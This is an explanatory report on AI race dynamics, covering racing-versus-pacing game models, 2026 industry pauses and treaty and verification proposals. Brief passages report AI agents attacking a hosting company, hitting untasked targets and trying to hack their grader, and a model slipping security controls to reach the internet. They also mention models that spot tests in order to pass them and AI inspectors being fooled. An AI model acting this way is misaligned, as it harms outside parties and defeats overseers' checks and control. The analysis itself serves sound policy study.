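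In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. If he is right, a new company could make its rivals safer, whereas the earlier examples assumed that it would make them hurry. In one of those examples, a new company reduced the overall danger only if its own risk was below 20%. If its good practices instead led its rival to lower its risk from 30% to 25%, the new company would reduce the overall danger as long as its own risk was below 35%.

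Amodei says this influence works partly through recruiting. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic must also race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which encourages others to race too. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. The strategy therefore reduces danger only if rivals copy Anthropic's precautions more than its speed, and recruiters' interest in a practice is weak evidence that they do.

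### How far leaders' estimates differ

Leaders' public estimates of the danger range from "not zero" to about one in four. Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10% or 20%. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Hassabis declined to give a number in July 2025 but called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. Altman, who described the threat starkly in 2015, has more recently said only that the probability is "not zero".

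Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2017 that people who promoted doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". In October 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S."

These statements are not all about the same risk. Amodei's 25% includes bad outcomes other than human extinction. It also seems to be an estimate for the world as a whole, whereas *p* in the simple game is the risk from whichever AI is finished first. Someone who gives a high figure for the world may still give a much lower one for his own company's AI.

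The statements may also be strategic. A high risk estimate can attract cautious researchers, advertise how powerful a company's products are, or support rules that burden competitors, while a low one can reassure customers and discourage regulation. A leader's private forecasts from before a public controversy would be better evidence of what the leader believes, as would a record of which safety results had led the company to delay a model.

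### Promises to stop if others do

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both answers at the start of *Racing to Ruin*.

Each man described the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. But a developer that planned to race regardless could have said the same thing without giving anything up, since nobody expected every competitor to pause. The Davos answers would be more credible if the companies accepted losses to make such a pause possible.

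In February, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. A company that feared its rivals would make this change, because stopping alone is the worst outcome in the simple game, but so would a company that wanted to protect its revenue. Observers could tell the two motives apart by watching what Anthropic did when it had a comfortable lead, because fear of being overtaken would then be a weaker excuse.

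The signatories of the July 2026 employee petition *Pacing the Frontier* included people with considerable control over the pace of development, such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research.

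The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it would help establish common knowledge, meaning that people know about a concern and know that others know about it too. Common knowledge can stop the spread of fear described earlier. But the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, and signing did not require anyone to slow down.

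### Pauses after the agents' intrusions

That same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, they attacked targets nobody had told them to and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. Anthropic, whose agents had caused less severe incidents, also paused some of its training.

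In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

These pauses suggest that evidence of danger can slow a developer even without an agreement. Tan doubted that a limited disaster would slow the race, but OpenAI did stop briefly. However, a company whose agents have broken into another company's computers also has to worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators. The September pause may be better evidence of a change in beliefs, because outsiders might never have noticed the incident that led to it.

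### The September call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI was now greatly accelerating work on its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

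Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Pacing, as he uses the word, allows training to continue but gives companies time to make their models safe and have others confirm that they are.

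Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, Hassabis expressed support, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman's quick promise is the kind of imitation Amodei hoped for. Mowshowitz later wrote that the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

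Zuckerberg thought an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, had signed the July petition and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks". In the models in earlier sections, each company has a single estimate of the danger, but people within a real company may disagree, and what it does depends on whose estimate prevails.

David Sacks, a technology investor, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that the concern might be genuine but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Rules that slowed every developer could help Anthropic stay ahead.

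However, an honest company in first place would also have reason to call for a slowdown. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a careful leader has room to pause that a laggard lacks. Anthropic's position therefore doesn't show whether its motive was caution or profit. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so his support for it doesn't show how much he would give up for safety.

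Correct beliefs and complete trust might not be enough to stop companies from racing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, and safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading AI is ahead of safety research.

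Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 25% a year, safety research advances half as fast as AI could, and the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If the firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 12.5% a year. Under the paper's formulas, racing together is more profitable than pacing together as long as the rate of disaster is below 12.5% a year. Two firms that both knew the rate was 10% would prefer to race, because their profits do not include the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Between 12.5% and some higher rate, the firms may settle on either racing or pacing. Above that higher rate, only pacing is stable.

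Some AI company leaders publicly give high estimates of the risk. Their companies might be racing even though they neither misjudge the danger nor fear a rival. If so, executives would be careful only if they wanted something besides profit, or if governments made their companies pay for the risk they impose on others.

### What governments agreed to

The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that President Trump refused to slow down AI. He dismissed claims that it could take over the world and said that the United States could not let China take the lead, according to the report.

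Those are two separate reasons to continue. A reliable agreement that slowed both countries should appeal to Trump if he mainly fears China, but if he thinks the danger is negligible, he would be giving up the benefits of faster progress for little in return. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Agreeing to talk requires little of either government, but an offer of mutual limits would show which of Trump's reasons mattered more. We would learn as much about China's government from its response to such an offer.

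On 29 September six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In early December the companies met officials, and each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

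None of these milestones limits how fast a company may advance. Auditors could help correct a developer that underestimates the danger of its own systems, if it listens to them. They would help less with a developer that knows the danger but fears falling behind.

### The delays of autumn 2026

In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably given up much of a lead of several months. Delaying a release can cost a company a lot of revenue, but the company can still use the model internally to build the next one. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when internal capabilities stay hidden for longer, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

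On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay.

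*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Losing six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) explains that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the pause, so it probably lost less ground than that. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

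*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, is much more sceptical. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, before its shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

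The prospectus gave a narrower reason for the delay, which was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Better security can prevent misuse, but it also keeps rivals from copying the model, so a company that cared only about winning might accept a short delay to improve it. Time spent on alignment is better evidence of caution, at least if the work would not also make the product more attractive to customers.

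Amodei proposes a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. The comparison is rough, but one would expect a company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals to do less alone than it wants everyone to do. However, Amodei describes the 14-day rule as an experiment, and a company in the lead could also benefit from a longer wait for everyone.

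Amodei's reasons for continuing to build have become harder to interpret. In January he said he would prefer a pause if everyone paused. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. A pause that included every country would remove the first objection but not the other two. He may therefore no longer prefer a pause that everyone joins, as a player in a stag hunt would, or he may have been thinking only of a pause that others would not join. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties.

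Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei both fear a Chinese victory, so a large part of their disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is and whether a pause could persuade China to negotiate.

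A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed that society limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also complained that the company made major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

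A company that feared its rivals could have made OpenAI's complaint, but so could one that wanted an excuse to continue. Anthropic may soon provide a clearer test. Amodei said he would extend the training delay if the company's security had not improved enough by January. If it hadn't and a competitor had just pulled ahead, extending the delay would risk leaving Anthropic further behind. Doing so anyway would be much stronger evidence of caution than anything either company said in 2026.

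### Role-playing the race

Because this history has happened only once, researchers have also asked people to act out an AI race. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that its facilitators ran over four years. Participants play leaders in governments and AI companies who decide how to develop increasingly advanced AI and can compete or negotiate.

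The facilitators found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could abruptly change the course of a game.

The exercise was designed for teaching and exploration, and its findings come from the facilitators' observations rather than controlled comparisons. The designers decide which technologies are possible and how dangerous they are, so a catastrophe in the game is not independent evidence that one is likely. Participants don't stand to lose a real company or war, so they may take risks that real leaders would avoid.

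The games also don't show how often one mistaken player can start a race. To find out, researchers could tell every player in some games that the risk was 30%. In other games, they could tell one player that it was 5% and the rest that it was 30%, then compare how the players who were told 30% behaved in the two sets of games.

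## Agreements to slow down that each side can check

A company that agrees to slow down needs a reason to keep its word when a rival could quietly speed up. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping was permanent, but real developers can resume, and the threat of resuming may be enough to make them keep an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh work out when that threat is enough in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which they finished less than two weeks after Amodei's call for pacing.

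### Racing and pacing

In this model, the two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a flat-out race), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. The safety threshold is the most capable AI that anyone knows how to make safe. As in the previous section, a disaster can happen only while the leading AI is above this threshold. Disaster then arrives at a rate λ, and a pause does not remove the danger until safety research catches up.

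As before, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. A racing firm always goes at full speed. A pacing firm that is level with its rival advances at speed *g*, so its AI stays exactly at the threshold.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold, and λ is the same at any distance above it. By racing instead of pacing, a firm adds (1 − *g*)α to the growth rate of its profit if its rival keeps pacing. If the rival races too, the addition shrinks to (1 − *g*)(α − β). Racing pays when the addition is larger than λ, which gives two cutoffs and three regions:

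- When λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), a firm gains by racing even if its rival does the same. Only racing is stable.
- When λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing pays only if the rival fails to respond. Racing and pacing can both be stable.
- When λ is above (1 − *g*)α, racing does not pay even if the rival never responds. Only pacing is stable.

If the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research, the same cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make a race as valuable to the firms as it is under the growing danger.

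With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table gives a firm's expected payoff as a multiple of its current profit, with future profits discounted at a rate of 3, as in several of the paper's examples.

| λ | Both pace | Both race | It races and its rival keeps pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.526 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 |

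At 0.9, each firm would like to race while the other paces. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can still last if each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach.

The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is four years, profits grow by 25% a year when both firms race, as in the previous section's example, and the cutoffs are disaster rates of 12.5% and 25% a year.

Firms that wait too long to agree to slow down may find that it is no longer in their interest. Suppose λ is 0.9 and two evenly matched firms are already above the safety threshold. Under the paper's formulas, they will pause only if safety research can catch up within about six months. Otherwise, they would rather accept the danger and keep racing. More patient firms would wait longer. In practice, nobody can observe the threshold, so firms may also disagree about whether they have passed it.

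### A firm that underestimates the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the rate λ. This calculation extends their model to a firm that is mistaken about it. Suppose λ is 0.9 but one firm believes it is 0.4. That firm expects 0.417 from racing if its rival also races, and more if its rival does not. It expects only 0.400 from pacing. It therefore races whatever its rival does, and the careful firm's threat to race has no effect.

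The careful firm puts the rate at 0.9 and would prefer that both firms pace. But once its rival pulls ahead, the rival's AI determines the danger, so the careful firm would only lose profit by pacing, and it races too. Each firm's true expected payoff is then 0.345, about 14% less than if both had paced.

Better monitoring would not help here, because the careful firm already knows what its rival is doing. Persuasion might help, and the mistaken firm would only have to accept a figure above 0.5, not 0.9. Faster safety research could also work. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.3. Pacing would then be worth 0.435, so even a firm that put the rate at 0.4 would prefer it to a race. An agreement might therefore include a firm that never changes its mind about the danger, as long as it gives up little by going slowly.

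### Hidden models

In another version of the model, a new AI stays internal for a fixed lag before it earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that cheats can therefore race unseen for the whole lag. Once the rival finds out, it can match the cheating firm's speed but cannot close the gap. If the lag is a year and a firm doing safety research advances at half speed, the cheating firm keeps a lead worth six months of full-speed progress.

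The next table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, with a four-year unit of time.

| Rate of disaster per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 12.5% or less | none |
| 15% | 4 months |
| 17.5% | 9 months |
| 20% | 17 months |
| 22.5% | 29 months |
| 25% or more | any lag |

When the rate of disaster is 25% or more, a firm has no incentive to cheat, so it doesn't matter how long its rival would take to notice. Below that, pacing depends on the threat of a response, and a long lag before the rival notices weakens that threat. These figures depend on how much firms value the future. The example discounts profits at 75% a year. If the discount rate were 30%, the longest lag at which pacing holds, given a 15% rate of disaster, would rise from 4 months to 14.

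Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months in 2026. A company that delays a release for safety also hides its progress from rivals, unless it tells them about the model in some other way. In the example, a four-month lag is barely short enough at a 15% rate of disaster and too long at any lower rate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators like those Amodei proposed could shorten the lag by tracking internal research.

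Transparency makes pacing possible but cannot guarantee that firms will choose it, because both firms racing remains an equilibrium whatever the rate of disaster. In the model, internal AI is also harmless until release. OpenAI's September incident involved an internal model, so real secrecy may be more dangerous than the model implies.

### Promises that depend on the other side

Under the conditional pause that Hassabis and Amodei favoured in January, two developers who each promise "we will stop if they stop" can both keep their promises by racing forever. A conditional commitment works better once both have already slowed down, because each then has something to lose. To start slowing down, they need a shared date or a developer that goes first.

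A developer with a small lead may lose little by slowing down first. In one example in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm at the safety threshold has a lead worth about five months of flat-out progress, if the unit of time is again four years. It slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had never slowed down. If the rival also slows to that pace, the same formulas give the leader 0.370. Slowing down first is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will join in.

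Threatening to race forever after any breach is dangerous when evidence is unreliable. Suppose monitoring produces a false alarm in 5% of years. An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would have only a 60% chance of lasting ten years, even if nobody cheated. A more practical agreement would define what counts as a breach, who decides, and how a developer can clear its name before the others speed up.

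Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a state caught in a violation could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. They note that this might fail because if inspectors find one secret data centre, other states will wonder how many more there are.

### What each side can check

Verification methods differ in what they can detect and how quickly. The delays in this table are rough inferences from how each method works, since none has yet been tested in an AI agreement.

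| Method | What it could detect | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Unreported models, faster training | Days or weeks |
| Reports on internal models | Progress that companies admit to | Until the next report |
| Tracking of chips and data centres | Large new sites, missing chips | Months, often before a site opens |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Unpredictable |
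| Guarantees built into chips | Forbidden training on those chips | Almost none, unless someone tampers |

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 possible verification methods and compares many of them with existing practice. For example, full-time inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Evaluators in AI companies could do a similar job, but they shorten the lag only if they are allowed to tell rivals, or a body that rivals trust, what they find. An evaluator who reports only to the host company may make that company safer without reassuring anyone else.

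Reports on internal models are easier to falsify. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions sign each declaration that no forbidden research is under way. A lie would then require several people to take part. Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared research does not explain.

The most advanced chips are easier to count than ideas because only a few companies make them, but inspectors would also need to examine how the owners use these chips.

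A secret project inside a state is the hardest to detect, and may come to light only if someone reports it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families. Inspectors could also demand access at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already request such inspections anywhere in another member state, which may not refuse, but none has ever done so. A right of inspection may deter little if governments think nobody will risk using it.

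### Guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie examine a proposal to give each AI chip a second processor, sealed against tampering. This processor could prove how the owner had used the chip or block uses that an agreement forbade. A state could then show that it had kept to a limit on training without revealing everything else it had computed.

They test whether such an agreement would last with a simple game between two states. Mutual compliance is worth 1, and both a catastrophe and losing the race are worth 0. Let *V* be the value of winning the race safely, *p* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the state that cheats first goes on to win if no catastrophe happens. Neither state gains by cheating when

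*V*(1 − *p*)*w* < 1.

If *V* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, the agreement holds as long as *w* is below 74%. Quick detection keeps *w* close to 50%, because the other state can respond before the cheating state gains much of a lead. If *p* is above one third, a state does worse by cheating than by complying, even if cheating is sure to make it win.

This result can also fail if a state misjudges the stakes. Suppose it believes that winning is worth three times as much as compliance. With *p* still at 10%, it will cheat unless *w* is below 37%, and even instant detection leaves *w* at about 50%. Aarne and Petrie also concede that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic, since most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Treating defeat as less bad than catastrophe could make cheating more tempting, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low.

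It is not obvious whether chips should only report violations or prevent them. If chips only report, a state that leaves the agreement can immediately use all its computing power, and a very fast race could follow. If chips prevent violations, a state that finds a way around the restrictions gains a larger advantage, because its rivals are still bound.

Each side would also have to trust the device. The two could design it together, or each could supply one of two processors whose outputs had to match. Inspectors could take apart one in every thousand finished chips to look for tampering. They would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips, but only about a 10% chance with a batch of 100. Small batches matter because a thief might need just one altered chip to copy a powerful model out of the system. Chips without the device would remain in use for years, so an agreement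 would have to register those too.

### Treaty proposals

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models what the United States and China might agree to, starting with a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but each does better to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. The model produces conditions for cooperation only when it includes existential and other shared risks that build up over time. A government that dismissed those risks would therefore still see sabotage as its best policy.

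In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain that depends less on fear. The leader in a technology race shares some of its older discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up its own research. Their model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

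Sharing technology can work where payments fail, because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. If the leader only paid the laggard to stay out, the gap between them would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader stopped paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal.

In one of the draft's examples, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard prefers to race if the lead is one discovery, and the leader prefers not to share if it is three or more. The bargain can survive even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because a laggard that receives discoveries for free may gain little by doing its own research.

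This bargain could appeal to a laggard that underestimates the danger, since it offers technology as well as safety. But the leader keeps building, so if the leader is the mistaken developer, the bargain removes its competition and leaves its own AI as dangerous as before. Critics of the nuclear treaty have also pointed to evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons.

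Sharing safety research can also backfire, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). In its model, two states can each deploy either their most powerful technology or a weaker version that they understand better. In an example with fairly low enmity, both always deploy the most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, and they hold back if the risk is above about 20%. A safety improvement that moved the risk from just above this range to just below it could make a disaster more likely overall. An agreement to share safety research might therefore also need to limit what states may deploy.

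Stafford and colleagues find that the most dangerous laggard is one that strongly fears losing and is just capable enough to win by cutting corners. Letting it catch up can make the race safer if enmity is high. If enmity is moderate, the same laggard would have waited rather than cut corners, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. A treaty that froze a large gap between bitter rivals could leave the weaker one with a strong reason to cheat.

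The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, has drafted a much stricter treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

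- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Training with less than 10²² would need neither.

The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 unmonitored chips would need four years to reach the upper limit.

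Scher and colleagues want every country to join the treaty. They estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Sanctions and, as a last resort, the disruption of forbidden projects would back up the treaty. They admit that the political will for it does not exist, and that America would lose its lead in AI by joining. A government that saw little danger would have no reason to give up such a lead, however good the inspections were.

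### Secrecy, breakout and better algorithms

Companies and armed forces may refuse inspections that reveal their secrets. Scher suggests that an AI could review a company's code and report only signs of forbidden research. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the AI saw all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

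One side could also hide a whole project. A very large project would be hard to conceal, but a smaller one might not be, and Scher thinks secret AI research would be harder to find than past weapons programmes. Verification can therefore make a large secret project risky without ruling out every small one.

Another objection is that restraint will collapse near the end of the race, when a short sprint could win it and later punishment matters little. In Aarne and Petrie's game, with *V* at 1.5, a developer with a 90% chance of winning by cheating will hold back only if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at more than about 26%. A developer that estimates the risk at 10% will break the agreement.

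The best reply is to stop well before that point, so that a breakout takes much longer than detection. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is not enough by itself, because a state that took over a monitored site with 100,000 chips could pass it in less than six hours at the speed assumed above. But training a model with a thousand times that much computation would take nearly eight months, which would give other states time to respond. Chips designed to block forbidden work could add to the delay.

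Better algorithms will weaken any fixed limit on computation. If they halve the computation needed for a given result every year, after five years a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would match one that takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the coalition change the limits and restrict research into better algorithms.

Restrictions on research are harder to check than limits on training. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight is half the number that the draft treaty would let anyone own without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to detect.

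A legal ban might also discourage most researchers from working on frontier AI. Scher guesses that it would cut such work to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is most plausible while progress depends on thousands or tens of thousands of skilled people, who have careers to lose and colleagues who might report them. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project could copy them instead of recruiting people. An agreement would then have to control who holds those systems, and reaching one would be easier before they exist.

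## Persuading or constraining a developer who sees no danger

A developer that sees no danger has little reason to agree to slow down, because it would give up the prize and, as far as it can tell, get nothing in return. Other developers and governments can try to change its mind. If that fails, they can try to make reckless building slower, more expensive or illegal.

### Evidence that could move its estimate

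In the simple game, a developer no longer wants to build alone once it puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%. How much evidence this takes depends on its starting estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies its odds of catastrophe by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the AI were going to cause a catastrophe than if it were not.

| Developer's starting estimate | Strength of evidence needed to reach 10% |
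|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 0.12% | 92 |
| Exactly 0 | No evidence is enough |

A developer can learn much more from a failed safety test than from a passed one. Suppose a safe AI passes a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 70% of the time because it can often recognise a test. If a developer initially puts the probability that its AI is dangerous at 5%, a failure raises that estimate to 24%, while a pass lowers it only to 3.7%. A single failure could make this developer willing to hold if its rival did. If the developer had started at 0.12%, the same failure would raise its estimate only to 0.7%.

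Real incidents are harder to dismiss than demonstrations, because nobody staged them. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents' intrusions, but rivals could still conclude that OpenAI had been careless and that their own systems were fine. Companies could counter this by sharing the tests their models failed, so that rivals can run them on their own models. A developer may also trust an outside evaluator more than a competitor that would profit if the developer slowed down.

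People who are new to the subject seem fairly easy to persuade, but the head of an AI company has usually heard the arguments before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 60% of attendees with little prior knowledge raised their estimates of the risk after a single event at Harvard, and none lowered them. But the audience was already unusually worried. Afterwards, 96% agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates.

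### Why the same evidence leaves experts apart

Some experts may disagree about AI's existential risk because they don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Many were unfamiliar with specific AI safety ideas, although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

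In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week experiment in which 22 people discussed the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The eleven sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and the eleven concerned participants were experts in the field. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain why they still disagreed. Even the concerned group's small shift was partly due to outside events, since three of the six who lowered their estimates credited policymakers' new attention to AI.

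The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best candidates was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could operate on its own and resist shutdown, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. Their median estimates for a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

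Such disagreements can last because people start with different prior beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which proves that rational people with the same priors must agree once their current estimates, and their rationality, are common knowledge. When priors differ, the same evidence can push estimates further apart. Suppose that both groups saw evidence that was ten times as likely if AI was dangerous as if it was safe. The sceptics would move from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned group from 20% to 71%. Both would have reasoned correctly, yet the gap would have grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

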